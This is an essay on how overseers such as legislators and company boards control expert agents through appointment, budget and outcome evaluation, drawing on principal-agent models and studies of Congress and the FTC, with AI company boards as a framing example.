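# Can overseers control experts through appointment, budget and the judging of results?

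## Overseers, experts and three ways to steer them

In much of modern government and business, people answer for work they could not do themselves. Legislators oversee agencies full of chemists and economists, and company directors oversee engineers. Political scientists and economists have long asked how far such overseers control the experts under them. Scholars in one tradition, which grew out of studies of the US Congress, are fairly confident that overseers have a good deal of control because they choose the people, supply the money and judge the results.

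The boards of AI companies now face the same problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a seven-seat board. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four seats was vacant in October 2026. The Trust exists to hold the company to its stated mission, and its members own no shares in the company and come from many fields. In July 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis (Anthropic, 2026). In October the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs also joined (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Both are eminent, but in fields other than training large AI models.

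A board can also recruit from inside the field. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 to sit on its Safety and Security Committee, where he hopes to "provide expertise" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). This helps, but one expert on a committee cannot follow every experiment that a large research staff runs. Boards of ordinary companies start with less expertise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* reports that two-thirds of directors told the consultancy EY in 2025 that their boards do not know enough about AI, and only 23% describe themselves as fluent in it. Directors of a company that builds AI probably know more than that, but their job also requires more knowledge of AI.

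The *overseer* (economists say "principal") is the person or body that delegates a task and has the right to control how it is done. The *agent* is whoever carries out the task, such as an agency, a technical staff or an AI system. *Expertise asymmetry* means that the agent knows more than the overseer about the work and its likely effects.

Overseers usually delegate because of this asymmetry. Tai (2013) notes in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* that scholars since Max Weber have treated expertise as a basic rationale for government agencies. Hiring agents who knew no more than the overseer would remove the asymmetry, but such agents would be of little use.

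*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models voters and officials, with the public choosing between two actions. The public believes that one of them is right with probability p, which is at least one half, while an official knows which is right. This probability gives a rough measure of how well the public can choose without the official. At p = 0.95 it hardly needs the official, while at p = 0.5 its choice is no better than a coin toss. Since p is lower for technical questions than for familiar ones, it is presumably close to 0.5 for most directors deciding how to train a new kind of AI system.

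### Hidden aims and hidden action

Knowing less than the agent would do the overseer little harm if the agent shared the overseer's goals and worked hard to achieve them. But the overseer often cannot tell whether the agent does either.

An agent has *hidden aims* when the overseer cannot tell what the agent wants. For example, a saver interviews two financial advisers who both know the field. One wants the savings to grow, and the other wants to sell whichever fund pays the highest commission, but both say the same things at the first meeting. Maskin and Tirole call an official "congruent" if the official shares the public's preferences and "noncongruent" if not. In their model, the public cannot tell at first which kind it has.

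*Hidden action* concerns what the agent does. The standard example is the doctor. A patient goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more, but Arrow (1984) observes in *The Economics of Agency* that, for the same reason, the patient cannot check whether the doctor is as diligent as possible. Results give only a partial clue, because recovery doesn't depend on the doctor's effort alone, and a patient may die despite careful treatment or get well despite careless treatment.

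Economists often call these problems "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", terms from the insurance trade. Arrow prefers "hidden information" and "hidden action". His "hidden information" is broader than hidden aims, since it includes anything relevant that the agent has observed and the overseer has not, such as a life-insurance customer's knowledge of a weak heart. Aims matter most for controlling experts, because they determine what an agent will do with everything else it knows.

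The remedy for hidden aims is *selection*, which means getting agents with the right aims into the job, and the remedy for hidden action is *discipline*, which means giving any agent, whatever its aims, a reason to behave well. In Maskin and Tirole's account, elections can do both, because a noncongruent official may serve the public to stay in office, and voters may remove those who do not. Discipline can also hinder selection. If it works so well that noncongruent officials act exactly like congruent ones, voters cannot tell which kind they have elected until the discipline lapses.

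### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how much an overseer with full legal power, such as a board, actually decides. It separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. An overseer with formal authority can always overrule the agent, but if the agent knows much more and their aims are not too far apart, the overseer will refrain and the agent will hold real authority.

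In the model, an overseer and an agent, such as a board and its management, must choose one of several projects or none. At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and each learns either everything or nothing. The overseer learns everything with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Some projects are bad enough that neither party would choose one without this information.

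If the overseer learns the facts, it picks its own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If the overseer learns nothing and the agent learns the facts, the agent proposes the agent's favourite and the overseer approves it. That is a sensible thing for the overseer to do, since on average the proposal beats doing nothing and the overseer has no better idea. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. So the agent decides, in effect, with probability

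(1 − E) × e.

If a board understands one proposal in five (E = 0.2) and its staff nearly always knows what it is doing (e = 0.9), the staff decides with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The board decides with probability 0.20, and in the remaining 0.08 nothing happens. The minutes would show that the board approved every project, even though in nearly three-quarters of cases it had no independent means of judging what it approved.

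Whether this is bad for the board depends on how well the staff's favourite projects suit the board. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of the best available payoff that the overseer gets, on average, when the agent chooses. If the best payoff is 100 and α = 0.5, the board can expect 0.20 × 100 from its own choices and 0.72 × 50 from the staff's, or 56 in all. With α = 0.9 it can expect 84.8. The gain comes from having a staff whose aims are closer to the board's, since the board knows no more about the projects than before. This is why many writers on the control of experts put appointment first.

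The board could instead learn more, but in the model, staff who expect to be overruled more often have less reason to investigate, so e falls as E rises. Suppose the board doubles E to 0.4 and the staff's e drops to 0.7 (the model gives the direction of the drop, but its size is invented). The staff's share of decisions falls to 0.42. With α = 0.5, the board's expected payoff rises from 56 to 61. With α = 0.9, it falls from 84.8 to 77.8, not counting the directors' time. Closer supervision therefore helps when the overseer has reason to distrust the agent, but it can leave the overseer worse off when the agent is sound.

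This result concerns the search for good projects, so it is not a general case against scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole note that more checking makes the agent behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. Much of what a safety committee does is closer to this kind of checking.

Ordinary conditions such as overload and urgency shift real authority towards the agent, even though the overseer keeps every formal right. A board with many projects learns less about each, and the shorter the time in which a project is worth doing, the less thoroughly the overseer investigates it. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it reaches them, by which time they can do little except approve it. An AI company racing its competitors is likely to face overload and urgency at once.

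In the model, rubber-stamping depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's favourite project is always worth something to the overseer. If it were on average worse than doing nothing, an uninformed overseer should refuse every proposal. The second is that an uninformed overseer has nothing to bargain with. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that this can fail. If some projects would harm the overseer, and the agent can supply evidence that the overseer can verify, the overseer can withhold approval until the agent has ruled those projects out. A board that cannot tell which of two research plans is better may therefore still be able to insist on proof that neither is dangerous, provided such proof exists in a form that directors can check.

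### Three levers

An overseer who cannot follow an expert's work can still influence it through appointment, budget and outcome evaluation. *Appointment* means choosing who does the work and removing those who disappoint. *Budget* means granting or withholding the money the expert needs. *Outcome evaluation* means rewarding, keeping or dismissing the expert based on results, without assessing how the expert got them. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that congressional committees steer US agencies largely through such incentives, even when they seem not to be watching. This thesis is now known as congressional dominance.

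The three methods are attractive because none requires the overseer to understand the work in detail. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a good appointment raises α, the probability that the agent's preferred project is also the overseer's. A large enough reward for results has much the same effect, since an agent who gains more from the overseer's success than from any private preference will always propose the overseer's favourite project. The overseer can then look less closely, so the agent's real authority grows.

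Controlling experts through budgets and rewards for results seems to work better for some kinds of work than for others. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler on General Electric in the 1980s. Headquarters gave its long-established businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses. It stayed closely involved in aircraft engines, aerospace and medical equipment, where new products and uncertain returns made bonus schemes harder to write. In medicine, Arrow found that doctors' fees did not depend on whether patients recovered, apart from liability for malpractice, although the theory suggests that they should. Professional ethics and reputation mostly took the place of incentives.

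The levers also differ in when they operate. *Control before the act* consists of rules, approvals and checks that apply before an agent does something, and *control after the act* consists of the rewards and penalties that follow. Outcome evaluation is always control after the act, because it needs an outcome to judge. Appointment and budget can be used at either time. A board chooses its chief executive before the act and can dismiss one after it, and it can refuse to fund a project or cut the funds later. A later penalty may still influence the agent beforehand, provided the agent expects it and cares about it.

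Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between prior approval and full delegation, which they call contingent delegation. The agent may start a project without permission, and the overseer may examine it afterwards and stop it, at a cost c. The overseer will stop the project only if letting it run would be worse than bearing that cost. If stopping costs 40, a board will stop a project that would lose it 100 but not one that would lose it 10. The agent therefore gets its way only in minor disagreements, which is roughly what a busy overseer wants.

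### Two tests of control

Legal powers, then, are poor evidence of control, and so is a lack of conflict. Staff who do what their board wants may have wanted the same thing anyway. A board that rarely intervenes may have lost control, or may have so much control that it doesn't need to intervene. The answers to two questions are better evidence.

An overseer's control can be tested by seeing whether the agent's conduct changes when the overseer's wishes change. Weingast and Moran applied this test to Congress. If a committee really steers an agency, new members with different preferences should change the agency's policy. The same test applies to a company. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust replaced its directors with people of quite different views and the research plan stayed the same, the Trust's four seats would give it much less control than they appear to.

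An overseer can correct a mistake in time only if it finds out about the mistake, can reverse it, and does so before the harm is final. Even when an agent is thoroughly responsive, the correction may come too late. After the 1976 election, nearly all the members left the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency. Their successors were much less keen on consumer activism. Weingast and Moran explain that the commission could not adjust at once because it had many proceedings "in the pipeline". From 1979, Congress spent two years halting the ones it most disliked. Congress could tolerate the delay because an agency can drop an unfinished rule. Conversely, a board that can halt any project within the hour may have no influence over what the staff proposes next.

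Timing matters much more when an action is irreversible. In the language of contingent delegation, c becomes infinite. The board keeps its formal right to overrule the agent but can't use it once the agent has acted. Dismissals and budget cuts can still improve the next decision, if there is one. Christiano joined OpenAI's board out of concern about a case in which there might not be one, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to AI systems. He put the risk at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years, based on subjective belief rather than a model. In the statement giving these estimates, he also asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can check a company's behaviour while there is still time to change it, but they would learn of a permanent loss of control too late to use any of the three levers.

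## The congressional-dominance argument and its evidence

Weingast and Moran set out to overturn the view that Congress exercised little control over regulatory agencies. That view rested on the visible behavior of Congress. Committees seldom held hearings on an agency, they approved its budget and new leaders with little discussion, and members who spoke about its work often showed that they did not understand it. Weingast and Moran take the political scientist James Q. Wilson as the spokesman for this view, since he wrote in 1980 that neither the White House nor Congress kept most regulatory commissions under close scrutiny, and that the commissions had substantial autonomy as a result. Similar complaints were made before the commissions existed. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) opens with a line that Woodrow Wilson, the future president, wrote in 1885: committees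 may command, but they "cannot superintend the execution of their commands".

Reformers of the time wanted to make Congress pay more attention to agencies through the legislative veto, which let it cancel a proposed rule without passing a new law, and sunset laws, under which an agency closed unless Congress voted every few years to keep it. Weingast and Moran thought neither would help because inattention was not the problem. They observed that Congress had already written legislative vetoes into 193 statutes and that the agencies concerned had not perceptibly improved.

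Hearings are more common now. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, counts a median of 221 critical hearings on agencies a year in the House and 82 in the Senate. In the article's 2017 draft, Feinstein calls both figures marked increases on a generation earlier. But the dispute was about what one can infer from a lack of hearings, not how many there are.

### Why control could look like neglect

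Weingast and Moran accept that Congress looks inattentive but deny that this shows it lacks control over agencies. Their argument starts from the needs of agency leaders, which committees largely meet. Appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents. Oversight committees influence who gets nominated long before the confirmation hearing, so a perfunctory confirmation may only mean that the committee has already ruled out the candidates it disliked. Committee staff keep in regular, informal touch with the agency. Committees reserve hearings and investigations mainly for punishing agencies that get out of hand.

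Officials know this and adjust in advance. If they expect a rule to bring a hostile hearing and a smaller budget, they don't propose it, so the committee has nothing to punish. Since hearings take up a lot of members' time, a committee whose agency behaves well will hold very few.

Weingast (1984), in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, explains members' ignorance by arguing that they judge an agency with a "decibel meter", listening for complaints from constituents rather than studying the agency's work. This is a form of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected or knowledgeable outsiders to report trouble. It takes very little effort from the overseer, but it detects only harms that somebody has noticed and cares to complain about. Weingast also quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who points out that an agency gains freedom in matters its committee doesn't care about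 by cooperating in those it does, so part of the agency may really be out of control, with the committee's consent.

A simple inequality, which is not Weingast and Moran's own, makes the logic clearer. Suppose an agency would gain b by going its own way, expects the committee to find out with probability d, and would then suffer a penalty s. It complies if

d × s > b.

If an agency would gain b = 10 by defying the committee, the chance of detection is d = 0.2 and the penalty if caught is s = 100, then the expected penalty is 20, so the agency complies and is never penalized. It would also go unpenalized if b were zero, because it already wanted what the committee wanted, or if d were zero, because nobody was watching and it did as it pleased. So we can't tell from the absence of penalties alone whether an agency is deterred, shares the committee's goals or is out of control.

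This is *observational equivalence*, which means that rival theories predict the same visible evidence, so we cannot use that evidence to decide between them. If a quiet year is equally likely under control and under neglect, someone who starts out thinking the two equally probable should still think so after ten quiet years. Weingast concluded that much of the earlier evidence for agency independence was "not evidence at all". That seems right, but that evidence doesn't support the theory of congressional dominance either, so the theory needs separate evidence.

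The two theories make different predictions only when the committee's wishes change, so Weingast and Moran looked for an agency where that had happened.

### The Federal Trade Commission, 1964–79

They chose what looked like the worst possible case for their theory. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and opticians, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 the agency was the standard example of a regulator out of control. The Senate Commerce Committee voted 15 to 0 to cut back its powers, and Time's *Open Season on the FTC* quotes one member, John Danforth, as saying, "If this doesn't stop them, I don't know what will."

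To measure what the overseers wanted, Weingast and Moran used scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group that rates legislators by how far they support its programme. Senators with higher scores were more likely to vote for an activist FTC, and the scores alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran therefore used the average score of the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs to measure how much regulation the subcommittee wanted.

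Weingast and Moran measured the FTC's behaviour by its choice of cases. The agency enforces many statutes and has to divide its effort among them. Consumer activists favoured the Truth-in-Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. They cared much less about the FTC's older staples, such as the labelling laws for fur, wool and textiles, or the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small shops from suppliers who give big chains better prices. If the subcommittee was directing the agency, a higher subcommittee ADA score should have gone with a larger share of Truth-in-Lending cases and a smaller share of the old staples. Weingast and Moran found this pattern in estimates covering 1964 to 1976. A higher score for the chairman also went with a larger share of Truth-in-Lending cases.

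After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six. Only two of the six had served on it before, both among the most junior. Average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. The ADA scores changed as follows:

| Average ADA score | 1977 | 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 | −31 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| Full Senate | 46 | 38 | −8 |

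Within two years, a subcommittee well to the left of the Senate had moved well to its right. Weingast and Moran therefore read the clash of 1979 as a new committee reversing its predecessors' policy, not as Congress belatedly reining in a runaway agency. Most of the rules attacked in 1979 had begun in Congress or at its urging. Congress had confirmed the FTC's power to make general rules in 1975, when many of the disputed proceedings were already under way, and as late as 1977 it was criticizing the agency for being too slow.

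The chairman who took the blame, Michael Pertschuk, had been the Senate Commerce Committee's general counsel and chief of staff, and had written much of the legislation that the FTC was enforcing. His appointment was a clear case of control by selection. But the committee that had shaped his outlook was breaking up as he took office in early 1977. Weingast and Moran allow that a chairman from the old guard may have been slow to adapt.

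The FTC's rulemaking also fits this account. In *Rules Without Reason* (1982), Muris counted sixteen major rulemakings in the fifteen months after the 1975 act and three more by the end of 1978, but only one important rulemaking after that.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the caseload estimates stop in 1976, before the subcommittee changed, so they do not test how the agency responded to the largest shift in its overseers' wishes. Weingast and Moran used the estimates to predict, not observe, that a 31-point drop would sharply reduce Truth-in-Lending cases. Second, Congress punished the FTC publicly from 1979. This is good evidence that Congress can stop an agency if it is angry enough, but the more interesting claim is that an agency gives way before it is punished, and that claim must rest mostly on the caseload figures.

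The membership changed at the start of 1977, but the scores in the table fell from 1977 to 1979, so the turnover may not explain the whole drop. The average for such a small group can also move a lot when one member changes. If one of six senators scores 90 and is replaced by one who scores 10, the average drops by 13 points.

Even if this reading is right, it is only partly good news for Congress, because the agency served a subcommittee whose views differed from those of the Senate as a whole. Weingast and Moran thought the real problem with American regulation was that a few legislators could protect "their" agencies to benefit their own constituents, and that tying agencies closer to committees would make this worse. A company board that leaves technical oversight to one of its committees runs a similar risk.

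### Other explanations of the caseload

The magazine Regulation, which had published *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, printed two critical letters a few months later. Paul Chassy, a law professor, had a more mundane explanation for each trend. He attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to Paul Rand Dixon's departure as FTC chairman. He said consumer-protection cases fell because the agency had switched from suing firms one at a time to writing general rules, and that Congress, if anything, was pressing it to bring more cases. Chassy also doubted the ADA scores, because Senator Wendell Ford, who chaired the subcommittee from 1977, scored low but had a good record on consumer protection.

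The other critic, Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, who had written a book on the FTC, objected that Weingast and Moran ignored the House and looked mostly at a single Senate subcommittee. The change in that subcommittee also coincided with more skilful business lobbying, discontent with the FTC across the political spectrum and growing public doubts about regulation. Pertschuk (1981) likewise blamed business lobbying for the revolt in Congress. If lobbying and public opinion influenced the senators and the commissioners at the same time, their behaviour would be correlated even if neither group was controlling the other.

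Robinson-Patman cases best illustrate the difficulty. Nearly 96% of the FTC's orders in fiscal 1963 concerned alleged violations of that act, according to a count by the legal scholar Richard Posner cited in an article in *Regulation*. A share that high could hardly change except by falling. Professional opinion also favored a decline. Muris (2026) writes in *Zombie Antitrust* that by the 1970s antitrust specialists almost unanimously thought this enforcement was perverting antitrust law, and that criticism had grown even inside the agency in the early 1960s. A share that falls steadily over thirteen years will be negatively correlated with almost anything that rises over the same period.

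Weingast and Moran's best answer is that professional norms change slowly, while the FTC's mix of cases responded from year to year to even small changes in the subcommittee's membership. Norms alone would not produce such quick responses. They did not deny that what happens inside the agency matters. A firm designing a factory must allow for unionised workers and unreliable supplies, but nobody could predict what it will build without knowing that it wants profits. Likewise, they argued, nobody could predict what an agency will do without knowing that it wants to please the committee.

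They also thought it could not be a coincidence that, across the government, committees' views matched the norms of the people working at the agencies they oversaw. Members from farm states, for example, dominate the agriculture committees, which oversee agencies that serve farmers, and urban and western members have similar arrangements. The match may not be a coincidence, but it could arise without deterrence. People who want to help farmers may simply be more likely to apply for jobs at an agency that helps farmers.

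The dispute continued in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published the full study, Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). Timothy Muris, who later chaired the FTC, re-examined the study in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran replied in the same issue.

The political scientist Marc Allen Eisner offered a fuller rival account in *Bureaucratic Professionalization and the Limits of the Political Control Thesis* (1993), attributing the change in the FTC to its professional staff. As the agency came to rely more on trained specialists, particularly economists, their standards increasingly shaped which cases looked worth bringing. This fits the decline of Robinson-Patman enforcement well, since economists had their own reasons for disliking the act. It fits less well with the abrupt halt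 after 1979, when it was Congress's attitude that changed.

The two accounts are partly compatible. If a committee wants fewer Robinson-Patman cases and gets a chairman who hires economists, the committee gets its way through the economists, at least at first. But professionals keep their standards when the committee changes, so the next overseer may not be able to control the agency through experts its predecessor chose.

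Kovacic and Winerman (2015) both had long careers at the FTC, and Kovacic chaired it for a year. Drawing on that experience in *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency*, they call political pressure on competition agencies "ubiquitous and relentless" and say it comes through appointments, funding, new legislation and routine oversight, among other channels. Mitchell (1984), in *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, found congressional oversight of the agency thorough. Both accounts are evidence against the older view that legislators were inattentive. They are weaker evidence that Congress dominated the agency, because one would also expect relentless pressure on an agency that keeps resisting.

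### What the agency wants

The political scientist Terry Moe made the best-known theoretical objection in 1987. He argued that scholars of congressional dominance had described the committee's side of the relationship in detail but said almost nothing about the agency's side. They listed the rewards and sanctions available to Congress and assumed that these worked. Ban and Hill quote him as saying that the theory offers "little more than an assertion" on this point.

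Congressional dominance is mostly a theory of s, the size of the penalty, in the inequality d × s > b. Moe objects that b and d matter as much and that both depend on the agency. Its officials have aims of their own, which may be worth defying the committee for. They also have resources, above all knowledge of the work, which they can use to hide what they are doing or to persuade the committee that nothing better is possible. Their expertise can therefore weaken the threat that was supposed to let the committee control them without expertise of its own. If b rises from 10 to 30 in the earlier example, the agency defies the committee even though the penalty is unchanged. It also defies the committee if b stays at 10 but its command of the facts lowers d from 0.2 to 0.05.

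A penalty must also be connected to the decision in dispute. Moe (1987), in *Interests, Institutions, and Positive Theory*, studied the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers. Business and labour most wanted to influence how the board decided cases, but its budget followed a technical formula based on the expected number of cases and had almost no bearing on those decisions.

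Whittington and Carpenter (2003) argue in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* that Congress cannot simply instruct the executive branch, because the president is elected separately and has separate constitutional powers. When an official acts and Congress does nothing, scholars usually debate whether Congress has delegated the decision and is content, or has abdicated. Whittington and Carpenter add *acquiescence*, in which Congress would have preferred something else but goes along with what the executive has already started. Their examples include the growth of executive control over the federal budget and the replacement of party patronage by merit hiring, where Congress did not substantially get its way. An observer who counts vetoes and hearings would find it hard to distinguish acquiescence from contentment. A Congress that acquiesces is in much the same position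 as the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, which approves whatever its staff proposes.

Weingast conceded a good part of this. In the 1984 article, Weingast calls the thesis "an extreme view" and uses it mainly to show that the opposite extreme, in which agencies dominate, does not fit the evidence. Weingast wrote that the article was not concerned with whether Congress dominates or only shares influence with others. The FTC evidence supports this modest conclusion reasonably well. The subcommittee probably influenced the caseload, but correlations from thirteen years at one agency cannot establish how much of the agency's conduct it determined.

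### What a hearing achieves

Much of this argument was hard to settle because nobody could say objectively whether an agency was doing what Congress wanted. Members disagree about what they want, and the value of a consumer rule or a fighter aircraft is a matter of opinion. Ban and Hill therefore studied a task on which almost everyone agrees, reducing *improper payments*, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Examples are a tax refund issued without the required checks, or a Medicaid payment to a doctor whose licence has been revoked. Both parties want fewer of them, and Congress has passed five statutes and held scores of hearings on the subject. Improper payments totalled $247 billion in fiscal 2022 alone, although agencies eventually recover around half.

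The measure can also be compared across agencies and over time, because it is the percentage of an agency's payments that are improper. Agencies estimate it by checking a sample of the previous year's payments.

Ban and Hill collected these rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021 and matched them with hearings on improper payments at which someone from the agency testified. Their main equation is

rate(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β × hearing(i, t) + γ × years since last hearing(i, t) + error.

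Here i is the agency and t is the year. The term α(i) accounts for permanent differences between agencies. The Treasury, for instance, pays out more than one dollar in five improperly, largely because it has trouble verifying claims for a tax credit for low earners. The term δ(t) accounts for anything that affected all agencies in a given year, such as a new statute. The coefficient β is the change in the year of the hearing, and γ is the further change with each year afterwards. If hearings work, γ should be negative.

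For each year after a hearing, the improper payment rate fell slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points for an agency and about 0.17 for individual programmes. Ban and Hill apply a 0.2-point fall to a federal highway programme that paid out $49 billion in 2021, $697 million of it improperly. The fall would save about $99 million and leave nearly $600 million in improper payments. In the year of the hearing itself, an agency's estimated rate rose by around 0.6 points, though with a wide margin of error. Ban and Hill think the most likely reason is that officials who have just had to testify look harder for mistakes and find more.

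Congress does not choose witnesses at random, so a hearing might follow a bad year after which the rate would have improved anyway. Ban and Hill checked for this and found that earlier changes in the rate did not predict hearings. The size of the effect is less certain. When they assumed a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, the drop was 1.5 points, which is substantial against an average rate of about 5%. When they used a newer method that avoids comparing agencies with others that have already had hearings, the estimates were very imprecise and showed no substantial effect. Overall, the results suggest a small improvement but do not rule out a considerably larger one or none.

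The mean rate of improper payments among programmes that had to audit their payments rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Some of the rise may come from changes in which programmes reported, but two decades of effort did not solve the problem. Other tools did no better. Only 80 of 34,419 recorded contacts between legislators and eleven agencies concerned payment problems, and House Appropriations Committee reports that mentioned improper payments had no clear effect. The rate fell from about 5% to 3.75% by 2013 after President Obama issued an executive order in late 2009 and Congress passed a law the next year. It later rose again, and further laws and orders brought no similar fall.

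Ban and Hill conclude that Congress's control of the modern bureaucracy is in doubt. Improper payments should be easy to control in one respect, since an agency's leaders have no obvious reason to want them. But many arise because the agency lacks information, or because applicants and contractors submit poor paperwork. An obedient agency may therefore fail to prevent them because it doesn't know how. Appointments, budget cuts and hearings are of little use when neither Congress nor the agency knows the solution.

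Feinstein reaches a more optimistic conclusion with a very different measure. Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning complaints about an agency's conduct in inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials, and checked whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year and whether the complaint appeared again the year after it first appeared. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. In an average year there were 656 infractions, of which 239 recurred. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from recurring, or about one in six of the 286 that would have recurred without them.

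In Feinstein's main example, Congress ordered the highway-safety agency in 2000 to build a system for collecting data on accident claims, after faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. The agency delayed. In 2002 a House subcommittee publicly criticised the agency's head, and the first phase of the system was ready nine months later.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ban and Hill measure how large a problem is, while Feinstein records whether anyone still lists it. If an agency cut its improper payments from 5.9% to 5.7%, inspectors would report them again the next year, and Feinstein would count a recurrence. The tyre system counts as a complete success because the agency could finish it. Hearings may therefore work well when an agency has put off something it knows how to do, and poorly when the problem has many causes and no end date.

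The 18.5% figure warrants caution. Feinstein finds that committees tend to hold hearings when they can credibly threaten new legislation, so they may choose problems on which agencies are readiest to yield. Extra hearings on other matters would probably achieve less. A complaint can also disappear from editorials and inspectors' lists simply because critics have moved on. But Ban and Hill's results suggest that a hearing prompts people to look harder for faults, which would make complaints more likely to reappear and so obscure some of the hearing's benefit.

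More hearings do not necessarily give Congress more control. Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, because one committee may then act when another would not. But Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus, and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. An agency that receives instructions from more committees can choose among them.

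Counting hearings is also an ambiguous measure of congressional control, for the reason Weingast and Moran pointed out. Feinstein (2019) compared how much attention oversight committees give to agencies of different designs, and concluded that independent agencies appear more independent of Congress as well as of the president. But a committee would also hold few hearings on an independent agency that it firmly controlled.

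The two studies of hearings also do not test whether agencies obey in anticipation. Both compare agencies that had a hearing with agencies that did not, but all of the agencies knew that Congress could call one. Ban and Hill say that they measure the effect of an additional hearing beyond that standing threat. If the threat worked perfectly, an additional hearing would have no effect. Improper payments persist, so control is probably not perfect, but the studies cannot show how much worse things would be if Congress had no power to punish. Learning that requires a sudden change in who gives the orders. The political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman studied changes of agency leadership, which provide many more such cases than one Senate subcommittee could.

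## Appointment and removal

A new agency head takes office on a known date, so researchers can compare the agency's output, such as inspections or lawsuits, before and after. They can do the same for a budget cut or a new law, and see which change the agency's work followed most closely. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) examined the output of seven US agencies over time, late in Jimmy Carter's presidency and early in Ronald Reagan's. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointments mattered most, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisation.

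This is better evidence of control than the FTC caseload, because it covers more agencies and includes the point when the overseers' wishes changed. It does not show that Congress was in control, because the president nominates agency heads and the Senate confirms them, so an agency that follows its new head may be following either. The ranking of the instruments is also less certain than the finding that agencies respond, because Reagan brought in new people, cut programmes and reorganised agencies at around the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

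Appointment may also work better than the other instruments because appointees use those instruments themselves. The political scientist David Lewis explains in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009) that appointees interpret vague or conflicting laws and decide what money to request, which rules to write and where to put staff. An overseer who appoints well leaves these decisions to someone inside the agency, who can learn things about it that the overseer never will.

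### Selection and the threat of dismissal

In the inequality d × s > b, the threat of dismissal raises the penalty for defiance (s), and choosing the agent well lowers the gain from defiance (b).

Suppose a committee can judge only five of every hundred decisions that an official makes, and the official values the job at 100. The expected penalty for a bad decision is then 5, so the threat of dismissal deters the official only when the gain from that decision is less than 5. Instead of relying on supervision, the committee can appoint someone who wants what it wants. That official has no temptation to resist, and will decide the other ninety-five cases the same way as the five that the committee judges.

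Selection and the threat of dismissal also fail at different times. The threat has little effect on officials who are about to retire, so those who obeyed only out of fear will behave differently in their last months in office, while well-chosen officials will carry on as before. But selection ties the agency to what the overseer wanted when it made the appointment. Michael Pertschuk, for example, suited the senators who had employed him but not their successors. An overseer whose wishes change often will therefore need the power to dismiss officials, however carefully it chooses them.

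John Brehm and Scott Gates provided some of the best-known evidence for selection in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997). They studied federal employees, police officers and social workers, who do much of their work out of supervisors' sight. Most worked hard anyway. Their attitudes to the job and the norms they shared with colleagues explained more of their effort than supervision did, so Brehm and Gates put more weight on recruiting the right people than on supervising them.

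These results may understate what supervision achieves, since managers probably watch the weakest workers most closely. Effort also differs from obedience, because a dedicated inspector may, with the full support of colleagues, work long hours on cases that a new agency head would rather drop.

### What loyalty costs

The United States has more than 3,500 presidential appointees, while other developed countries have between 100 and 200 politically appointed officials. Lewis argues that having so many appointees can weaken a president's control over agencies. If he is right, appointing loyal people is not enough to control an agency.

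Appointees can bring energy and new information to an agency that has become set in its ways. But they are less likely than career officials to have worked in the agency, to know its subject or to have managed a public organisation. They also leave sooner, which interrupts long-term plans and breaks up teams that span several agencies. Once outsiders hold the best-paid and most influential jobs, career officials have less reason to stay or to learn skills that are useful only there. A very able appointee may improve an agency at first, and this damage can stay hidden for years, until the experienced staff have gone and a second or third successor is in charge.

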